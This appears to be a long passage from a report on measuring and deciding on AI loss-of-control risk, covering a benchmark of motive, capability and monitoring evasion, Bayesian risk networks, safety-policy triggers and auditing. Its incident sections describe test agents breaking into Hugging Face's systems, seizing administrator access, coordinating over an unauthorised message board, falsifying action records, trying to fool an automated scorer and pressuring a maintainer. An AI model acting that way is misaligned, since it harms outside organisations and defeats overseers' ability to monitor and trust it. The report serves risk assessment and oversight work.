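| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | Researchers dispute a correct answer more and more firmly and record how soon the model gives in |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction | The model repairs faults in real software |
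| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | The model answers the same questions when told that it is under evaluation and when told that it is not, and a drop in accuracy counts as concealment |

An aspect's score is the average of its tasks, and a factor's score is the average of its aspects. The loss-of-control (LoC) score is the product of the factors:

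LoC score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variants each and ran all 400 cases in contained environments to test whether the score predicts failures. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out a harmful action specified in advance and a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, missed it.

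For the comparison by scenario, they multiplied only the three aspects that the scenario involved. A correlation of 1 would mean that failure rates rise with the score in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Across the 13 models, averaged over all scenarios | 0.84 |
| Across models and scenarios | 0.57 |
| Models changing themselves beyond what people authorised | 0.51 |
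| Undermining rival agents | 0.55 |
| Pursuing hidden objectives | 0.62 |
| Cooperating with other agents to get around restrictions | 0.64 |

These results support using the score to rank models, for instance to decide which to examine first. Capability alone would not give the same ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring.

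The ranking is less certain than 0.84 suggests. Even if the 13 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between individual results (0.57² = 0.32). Some of the rest is noise, because a model with a true failure rate of 30% can easily fail in 4 or 8 of 20 cases instead of 6.

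### Why the score is not a probability

The correlations can't show that the LoC scores are the right size, because they would be the same if every score were halved. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases, almost twice the highest LoC score of any model. The 32% is a failure rate in scenarios that the researchers chose, against one fairly weak monitor, so it isn't a probability of loss of control either.

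The scenarios also encouraged the misconduct. In one, the instructions were to keep a hidden copy of a dangerous file the model was supposed to destroy. Others presented safety restrictions as an obstacle to the model's work. A model that fails under such instructions may just be following them, so the failure rate doesn't show how often it would misbehave unprompted.

Another weakness is that the score and the test partly measure the same things. Huang and colleagues built every scenario from one aspect of each factor. Their sabotage tasks already measure how often a model completes a risky task without a monitor catching it, which is close to their definition of a failure. Some of the correlation therefore exists only because similar tests give similar results. Scenarios written by people who had never seen the list of aspects would be a harder test.

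Some of the tasks may not measure their aspects well. For example, the curiosity score, part of misaligned motive, goes up when a model asks a user to clarify an ambiguous request, even though many users would want it to ask.

Averaging also loses information, because a model with a power-seeking score of 1 and no other bad motive gets the same 0.2 for motive as a model that scores 0.2 on every motive. Multiplying the factors ignores any dependence between them, a question that Huang and colleagues leave open. Extended reasoning is a likely common cause in their data. Switching it on in Qwen3.5-122B raised the motive score from 0.29 to 0.39, and reasoning generally raised capability too.

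The paper also reports an experiment that is more informative about causes than the correlations are. Retraining Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good behaviour for its three worst motives reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the original model was best at reduced the rate to 30%, and doing both reduced it to 22%. If the two effects multiply, the expected result is 0.32 × (0.25 ÷ 0.32) × (0.30 ÷ 0.32) = 23.4%. If they add, it is 23%. The experiment therefore suggests that both factors matter, but it can't show that multiplying them is correct.

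### Estimating a network's tables from test data

The failure rate combines two outcomes from each of the 400 cases, whether the model carried out the harmful action and whether the monitor missed it. A network could make better use of the cases by treating these outcomes separately. They would then give estimates for two table entries, how often a model takes the harmful action in a given situation and how often a monitor misses it.

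When every relevant state is visible, estimating an entry is a matter of dividing one count by another. If there are few cases, the analyst can combine them with an expert's estimate by treating that estimate as a number of imaginary cases. In the illustrative network, oversight fails against a capable model with probability 0.4. Suppose the analyst gives this the weight of ten imaginary attempts, four of them successful, and monitors then miss 10 of 50 staged attempts by capable models:

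(4 + 10) ÷ (10 + 50) = 23%

The probability of loss of control before any other tests falls from 0.60% to 0.35%. The expert's opinion now has a sixth of the weight in this entry. The imaginary cases also prevent false certainty. If the monitors had missed none of the 50 attempts, the count alone would give zero, and the network would treat a successful attempt as impossible. With the imaginary cases, the estimate would be 4 ÷ 60, or about 7%.

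Variants of one scenario provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between variants. With 400 cases, 20 variants per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the data carry about as much information as 60 independent cases.

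Hidden states are harder because nobody can directly observe whether a model is disposed to attempt loss of control. A standard method, expectation-maximisation, starts with guessed tables and uses them to calculate how likely each tested model is to be disposed. It counts a model with a 20% probability as a fifth of a disposed model, recalculates the tables from these fractional counts, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing noticeably. But different tables can fit the same results. A low rate of failed tests may mean that few models are disposed, or that many are but usually pass. Thirteen models are too few to tell which is true, so the answer would again depend largely on the prior.

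Data like those of Huang and colleagues are more useful for the oversight entries than for disposition, because much of the motive came from the prompts. An analyst who fits tables to such data should estimate them from twelve models and predict the results for the thirteenth. Splitting the cases at random would put variants of the same scenario in both the fitting and test data, making the predictions look better than they are.

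### The incidents of July 2026

Real incidents are less artificial than simulations. In the most serious one, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security data, flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

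OpenAI had received warnings since May, when staff saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal software service and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline and closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. Agents soon found another way out. An analyst should therefore split the oversight node into one node for noticing a problem and another for stopping it, because people noticed the early signs but did not stop the activity for good.

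Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. For estimating how often incidents happen, those 700 agents amount to one event, because the agents read each other's messages and, as the attack grew, over 90% of those active on the board joined it. A rate of misconduct per agent, calculated from the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, would treat them as independent. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale, so the logs themselves have an error rate.

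The AISI hacking test in which Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer took place later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed.

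Anthropic searched its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems in six of 141,006 runs. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, and described simulations of similar conditions.

| Where | Harmful or unauthorised runs | Rate |
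|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic's first review of past tests | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 runs | 82% |
| Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 | 31% of runs | 31% |

The highest rate is about 19,000 times the lowest non-zero one, although both come from Anthropic. The two rates involve different models and measure different things. The simulation gave the model an impossible task every time, and an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct, whereas few of the 141,006 runs are likely to have combined a broken task with an open internet connection. A network should therefore have one node for how often a dangerous situation arises and another for what the model does in it. Anthropic says it doesn't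 know how often such conditions occur in deployment.

### Which nodes the incidents inform

The incidents are strong evidence about capability, because a model that has broken into a company's systems can clearly do so. They don't show that the model could perform every step that loss of control requires, such as staying hidden from people who are looking for it.

Observed failures also help estimate how well oversight works. Anthropic ran its current monitors on the records of its first three incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated it as correct. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so catching new incidents would be better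 evidence.

Propensity is harder to infer than capability or oversight, even from a complete record. In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It then edited the Mythos 5 record to make the signs of a real system clearer and reran the model from the edited point. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, and says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the goal of the Hugging Face attack as stealing test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

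Neither account describes agents pursuing a goal beyond their tasks. The incidents are therefore mainly evidence of a tendency to overstep limits to finish a task. That tendency should have its own node, separate from a disposition to attempt loss of control.

An incident can also reveal a missing part of the network. In the illustrative network, a model disposed to misbehave behaves better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5 instead mistook the real internet for a test and caused harm there. The network has no node for this error, and no number of clean propensity tests would have revealed the gap.

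### From near misses to catastrophe

The incidents should raise an assessor's estimate of the probability of loss of control, because they make several of its conditions more likely. But to estimate the rate of catastrophes from the rate of incidents, the assessor also needs the probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe. In the nuclear example, the corresponding probability was the 4 in 1,000 chance of death, which analysts could calculate from a detailed study of a reactor.

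OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic reported six incidents between them, none of which became a lasting loss of control. If each incident had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming one, the probability that none would is 0.9^6 = 53%. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, that probability is almost 100%. The observed outcome is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower figure, although the two figures imply rates of catastrophe that differ a thousandfold.

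The number of incidents is uncertain because it depends on who looks for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own. Without searches like these, a year with few known incidents could mean either that models behaved well or that monitoring was poor.

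Even people who know the details of an incident have to judge how close it came to loss of control. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was impressed by the scale of the cooperation and thought the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had wanted to fool people and not just a scorer. The 50% figure is a judgement about distance and can't be entered in a network as a probability, because AI systems might cover the remaining distance in months or never.

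### Predictions that can be scored

Assessors can make a network partly testable by having it predict events that will be settled soon, and recording the predictions in advance. For example:

| Prediction | Part of the network it tests |
|---|---|
| The next model will take a severely harmful action in fewer than 20% of runs of a fixed simulation | Propensity in a given situation |
| The monitors will catch a particular staged attempt | Oversight |
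| A red team will get past the monitors within two weeks | Oversight |
| Staff will stop a staged rogue deployment within a day of the first alert | Response after detection |
| A company will find an incident of a defined severity in its next 100,000 test runs | How often dangerous situations arise, and what models do in them |

Some existing forecasts could go on such a list if someone made them precise. At the end of August 2026, Cotra expected that within six months frontier agents would be capable of establishing a covert, persistent rogue deployment. Scoring this forecast requires an agreed test of "capable", because agents might be able to start a rogue deployment even if none is known by the end of February 2027.

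A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose one network gives each of 100 staged attempts a 90% chance of being caught, another gives 60%, and the monitor catches 80:

First network: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17
Second network: 0.8 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20

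Lower Brier scores are better, so the first network did slightly better, although it was overconfident. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.16. The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If something happens once in 100 cases, always forecasting 1% scores 0.0099 and always forecasting 0% scores 0.0100, so a network that gives the event zero probability scores almost as well as one that forecasts the true rate. A logarithmic score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once the event had happened.

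Good scores on these predictions would support the entries they test. They would not test the 0.5 probability of loss of control that the illustrative network uses when all its conditions hold, and halving that entry halves the final result.

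## When a fixed rule and a probability lead to different decisions

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether to release it, hold it back or add safeguards. It can estimate the probability of loss of control and compare that with a limit, or follow a rule-based trigger, which requires an action when specified measurements cross set thresholds. Developers mostly publish triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve AI companies, and the shared elements it lists include capability thresholds that require new safeguards.

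A fixed rule and a Bayesian network can use the same measurements. The rule combines yes-or-no findings with AND and OR, whereas the network weighs each finding by how probable it was under each hidden state.

### The triggers closest to loss of control

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a trigger that is explicitly about human control. A model reaches the "stealth and situational awareness" level if it can get around basic oversight AND can discover and use relevant details of its deployment, to the point where Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own internal use of the model. It may release the model, or use it internally for high-risk work, if

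(safeguards make the risk acceptable OR dangerous propensities are very unlikely) AND security is adequate

This procedure includes capability, oversight and propensity, but the first part of the condition does not apply to further development of the model. A model below the level counts as acceptable without it, because the model should lack the necessary capabilities. The illustrative network relies on a similar assumption.

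For its higher levels, Google also sets "alert thresholds". Crossing one means that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. If Google judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the threshold.

The misaligned AI entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage, deliberately or not, that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For such systems, Anthropic says it will report on their capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that such sabotage will not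 happen. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Loss of control is not a separate area. A model that reaches the "High" level in any area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for meeting that standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness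 Framework* supports the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally giving no level of assurance, which leaves it unclear how small the risk must be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Under the EU Code of Practice, loss of control is one of the risks that developers must assess. They are expected to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities and risk estimates. A developer could therefore use a trigger, a probability or both.

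### Warning levels borrowed from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies use a method called Indications and Warning to detect approaching threats. Analysts first list the behaviours that would signal a threat, called indicators, and then look for documented cases of them, called indications. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies the method to AI with seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals that seemed right in training, and gradual drift in behaviour.

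| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
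| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The definition of level 4 does not specify whether all four of its conditions must hold or any one is enough, and the classification of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face depends on which is meant. An analyst could count the agents' unauthorised access, falsified records and attempt to fool a scorer as three indicators in a single case, which would meet level 4 if one condition is enough. If all four are required, a single attack that began in a company's own tests does not qualify.

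A count of indicators can also include the same evidence more than once. If a model lies about its goals to avoid being shut down, that one lie can be counted three times, as deception, self-preservation and scheming.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave concrete mitigation strategies to later publications, so their levels warn of risk more than they determine a response. They argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. But the levels don't yield probabilities, so it is unclear which level would correspond to 5%.

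### Acting on a probability

The rule for acting on a posterior comes in two forms:

One decision rule is to act if the probability of the harm exceeds the risk tolerance. Another is to act if that probability, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the loss that acting would cause.

The company in the earlier example could gain $14 million from a release or lose $1.4 billion, so the second form gives a threshold of 1%, the same as a tolerance of 1% would. A regulator that counted harm to other people might set a stricter threshold.

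The second form is more useful when there are several possible actions. Suppose closer monitoring would cost $1 million and halve the probability. It is worth paying for when the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1,400) = 0.14%. At a risk of 0.17%, the company should monitor the model more closely but need not hold it back.

The probability must be specific to an action and a time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. An assessor should therefore estimate the risk under each available action. If a safeguard takes months to build, the assessor should estimate the risk at the time it will be ready. In the illustrative network, the probability was 1.67% for the model the company had tested but 2.5% for its successor, before any new tests.

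Verbal estimates are hard to use in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Even if the four lines are independent, nobody can tell whether "very unlikely" means a probability below 1%.

### Two rules and a 1% tolerance

The illustrative network has three tests with two possible results each, so there are eight possible combinations of results. The table compares a 1% tolerance with two fixed rules. Under the combined rule, the company holds the model back if the capability test is positive and it finds either misconduct (a failed propensity test) or a weakness in its monitoring. Under the misconduct rule, it holds the model back after any misconduct.

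| Capability test | Propensity test | Monitoring weakness | Loss of control | 1% tolerance | Combined rule | Misconduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Misconduct | Found | 10.7% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Positive | Misconduct | Not found | 2.3% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Positive | Clean | Found | 1.67% | Hold back | Hold back | Release |
| Negative | Misconduct | Found | 1.23% | Hold back | Release | Hold back |
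| Positive | Clean | Not found | 0.34% | Release | Release | Release |
| Negative | Misconduct | Not found | 0.17% | Release | Release | Hold back |
| Negative | Clean | Found | 0.16% | Release | Release | Release |
| Negative | Clean | Not found | 0.02% | Release | Release | Release |

The combined rule and the tolerance lead to different decisions in one case, when the capability test is negative but the other two results are alarming. The test misses one capable model in ten, so there is still a 9% probability that this model is capable. If it is, the probability of loss of control is about 14%, and 9% of 14% is about 1.2%. The rule leaves out this possibility because it counts a negative result as proof that the model is not capable. The same error could occur under Google's framework if a model were wrongly placed below the framework's capability level.

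The misconduct rule and the probability lead to different decisions in two cases. Under the rule, a company would release a model with a 1.67% risk because it passed the propensity test, although a capable model may have recognised the test. The company would also hold back a model with a 0.17% risk. Harmless models fail the propensity test 5% of the time, so with ten independent tests of this kind, the company would hold back about 40% of harmless models (1 − 0.95^10). AISI found that every model it examined in its hacking tests tried to cheat, so a company that applied the misconduct rule literally to such tests would release none of those models.

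There is still a case for stopping at a risk of 0.17%. These results raise the probability that the model is disposed to attempt loss of control from 4.4% to 22%. The risk is low only because the model is probably incapable of causing it, and its successor may be capable. Investigating now could be better than waiting until misconduct is dangerous, but the 1% tolerance doesn't reflect this unless the assessor also estimates the successor's risk.

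Both rules stay the same when the prior changes, but the decision under the tolerance can change. If an assessor thinks a capable model has a 1% probability of a dangerous disposition instead of 10%, the posterior in the third row falls from 1.67% to 0.16%. The tolerance then permits a release, while the combined rule still forbids it. With a prior of 50%, a positive capability test puts the risk at 1.9% even if the other two results are reassuring, so the tolerance forbids a release that the combined rule permits.

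Choosing the combined rule still implies a prior within a narrow range. If the network's other numbers are unchanged and incapable models are always a fifth as likely as capable ones to be disposed, the rule gives the same decisions as a 1% tolerance in all eight rows only for priors between about 6% and 8%.

### The cost of using the wrong prior

A rule may still be safer than a network with a badly wrong prior. The next table shows how many millions of dollars more the company would lose on average than if it used the right prior. For each figure, we multiply the cost of every wrong decision by the probability of the test results that lead to it, then add the products.

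| Method | If 1% is right | If 10% is right | If 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rule | 2.2 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Network with a 1% prior | 0 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Network with a 10% prior | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Network with a 50% prior | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0 |

Most of the $23 million comes from releasing the model when the capability test is positive, the propensity test is clean and the monitoring is weak, as an assessor with a 1% prior would do. If the correct prior is 50%, this combination of results has a 15.2% probability, and the expected loss after release is $131 million, against a gain of $14 million. The mistake therefore costs an average of 0.152 × (131 − 14) = $18 million.

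Neither the combined rule nor the network with a 10% prior ever does nearly as badly, and the network's largest loss is slightly smaller than the rule's. The main danger is that a company eager to release its model will choose a 1% prior after seeing the results. A fixed rule prevents that, and so does writing down the prior before testing begins.

### When it is unclear whether a rule has fired

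In 2026 a rule and an estimate of risk seemed to disagree at Anthropic. Its policy treats AI research as automated if

models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost OR (AI progress is twice as fast as without AI's help AND automation plausibly explains much of the increase)

"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If normal progress multiplies a measure of effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic compares the current pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

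METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the rule's threshold, an acceleration of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 can hardly affect the risk, but under the rule it can determine whether Anthropic's plans for stronger security and closer monitoring should already be in place.

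More evidence did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings to mean that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. An assessor working with probabilities could use the whole range, but applying the rule requires a yes or no answer.

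On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But the policy does not specify how probable a doubling must be to count as expected, and the same rule uses words such as "plausible" and "likely" without defining them as probabilities.

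A crossed threshold is also consistent with a low current risk. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, and stronger security takes time to build. Zinner points out that measures of progress lag behind the research, so by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the work that caused it is already done. A company that waited for its current risk to exceed a tolerance could start building stronger security too late.

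### Speed and commitment

A fixed rule can help when nobody has time to update a network. For example, a rule to stop testing after any security alert would have halted OpenAI's test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, without any estimate of risk. But the halt might only have delayed the attack, because the agents found another way out after a two-day pause in July. To prevent the attack, the rule would also have needed a condition for restarting the test.

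Fixed rules are supposed to bind a developer before it has a reason to make an exception. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the company can change the new policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. The same is true of any voluntary limit on a probability. A Bayesian network also gives a company more ways to avoid acting, because the company can change an entry in the network's probability tables without changing the published limit.

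Some fixed rules don't depend on any measurement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. A model can't avoid the wait by recognising a test, and disagreements about priors don't affect it. But the rule delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, and Anthropic still had to make a judgement about risk to choose the length of the wait. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement.

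A company can also use a network to choose its rule. In the table of eight outcomes, a company applying the 1% tolerance would hold the model back whenever at least two of the three results were alarming. This "two out of three" rule is as simple as the combined rule, and it matches the tolerance for any prior from about 8% to 28%, a much wider range than 6% to 8%. The company could adopt it before testing and apply it without a computer. The rule works because the three tests measure different things. The company would have to run the network again whenever it changed the model, the monitors or the tests.

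## What an outsider can read and audit

A company can publish a "two out of three" rule in one sentence, but its reasons for choosing that rule are in the network behind it. To judge the rule, outsiders need the method to be transparent, meaning that a reader can see why it gave a particular answer, and auditable, meaning that an independent party can check the inputs and repeat the result. A company that publishes a clear rule but keeps its test scores secret meets only the first requirement. Releasing all the data and code without an explanation lets specialists audit the method but does little to make it transparent.

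### Fifteen numbers and eighteen missing arrows

The illustrative network needs 15 elicited probabilities. An unrestricted joint probability table over its eight yes-or-no quantities would need 2^8 − 1 = 255, most of which experts could not sensibly judge. A reader can go through 15 numbers in an afternoon, pick out the doubtful ones and recalculate the result.

The network needs only 15 numbers because of assumptions that are not among those numbers, and the reader must check these too. The eight nodes form 28 pairs, and arrows connect only 10 of those pairs. For each of the other 18, such as A and the capability test, the analyst has assumed that neither node directly affects the other. The table for L also contains seven zeros, which rule out loss of control unless C, M and O are all true.

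A network's estimate is harder to explain than a decision under a rule. Under the combined rule, a company holds a model back because the capability test was positive and the red team found a weakness in monitoring. The analyst can help explain the network's estimate of 1.67% by leaving out one test result at a time. Without the positive capability test the estimate is 0.86%, without the monitoring weakness it is 0.94%, and without the clean propensity test it is 2.35%. So each alarming result nearly doubles the estimate, and neither would have taken it above 1% without the other.

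In a Bayesian network, the link between a score and the risk is a number that readers can dispute. A threshold rule is less transparent. Readers can see that a score crossed the threshold, but not why the threshold was set there or how much risk remains just below it.

### What an auditor has to see

| Item | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The graph, with reasons for the arrows and for the missing ones | Whether it omits a dependence or a route to loss of control |
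| Every table, with a source for each entry | Which numbers come from data, which from a panel and which from the developer |
| Raw test results, including repeated and abandoned tests | Whether the summary is accurate and the selection fair |
| The software and its settings | Whether the same inputs give the same output |
| A dated change log | Whether anyone changed the network after seeing a result |

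Pilditch published every table, so anyone can recalculate the 2070 result by hand, but this confirms only the arithmetic. An auditor has no record of past cases to compare with a 10% prior for a dangerous disposition, but can check who gave the figure, what question that person answered and what range they thought plausible, and then ask other experts the same question.

Test results are easier to check, provided the auditor has the same version of the model and the exact set-up. Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Results may change with the order of the answer options or with whether a question is multiple-choice. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

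Developers can also test auditors by planting errors for them to find. SaferAI's reviewer caught all three of its planted errors, but a reviewer who notices only half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight. With ten planted errors, that reviewer would catch all ten about one time in a thousand.

A rule is much easier to audit if its terms are precise. The auditor needs to know the rule's wording, the test results and how the tests were set up, and can ignore the network's priors and arrows.

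### How to get a wanted answer

Suppose a developer wants to release the model in the illustrative example, but the estimate of 1.67% exceeds its 1% tolerance. Any one of the following changes would bring the estimate below 1%.

| Change | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Lower the prior for a capable model's disposition from 10% to 5% | 0.83% |
| Drop the arrow from C to M and use the average, 4.4%, for every model | 0.73% |
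| Leave out evaluation awareness (A) and assume that every test looks like real work | 0.78% |
| Never ask a red team to examine the monitoring | 0.94% |
| Run seven more propensity tests of the same kind, if the model passes them all | 0.96% |

Most of these changes are easy to defend. For instance, a developer that drops the arrow from C to M could cite AISI's findings on cheating. An auditor who sees only the final network can't tell whether the developer changed it because of new evidence or because of the probability it gave. A change log at least shows whether the evidence or the probability came first.

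Selective testing is harder to detect, because a network doesn't show tests that nobody ran or reported. A developer could also try several versions of a propensity test and report only a clean result. In the network, a model that has the propensity but mistakes the test for real work has a 30% chance of passing. It would have an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent versions (1 − 0.7^5), so a single reported pass would be very weak evidence.

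To prevent this, a developer can commit to the graph, the tables and the list of tests before any results arrive, and let the auditor choose some of the tests. The developer may later have good reasons to change the network, as the incidents of July 2026 gave assessors reasons to add nodes. It can then publish the estimate with and without the change.

Companies can manipulate rules in similar ways, for example by changing a threshold. Anthropic lists two thresholds that it had updated since its previous risk report, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update doesn't necessarily weaken a threshold, and a published list of changes lets outsiders compare the versions. A company can also drop a commitment. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei, answering the critic Nathan Calvin, defended Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral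 commitments to slow or stop, saying the company needed flexibility.

A company can also choose tests that keep a model below a threshold. Suppose a rule applies once a model solves at least half of 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50%. The model will score below the threshold 41% of the time by chance. If the company runs the test three times and keeps the lowest score, that rises to 80%. The scoring method can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR counted cheating, and a threshold of 24 hours would have fallen between them.

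A company doesn't need to manipulate anything when a threshold is vaguely worded, because it can choose the interpretation it prefers. METR and Anthropic read the threshold for automating AI research differently, even with much of the same evidence. Every reader can see vague wording or a rewritten threshold, but they can see a lowered prior only if the company publishes its probability tables.

### METR's audit of a loss-of-control judgement

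In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic's argument resembles a Bayesian network without numbers. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

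The structure of the argument is easy to follow, but readers can't reproduce the result because they may assign different probabilities to the same words. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance of preventing the resulting harm, which leaves a 0.25% chance of misalignment with unprevented harm. Another might choose 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%. A company that tolerates a risk of up to 1% would accept the first estimate and reject the second.

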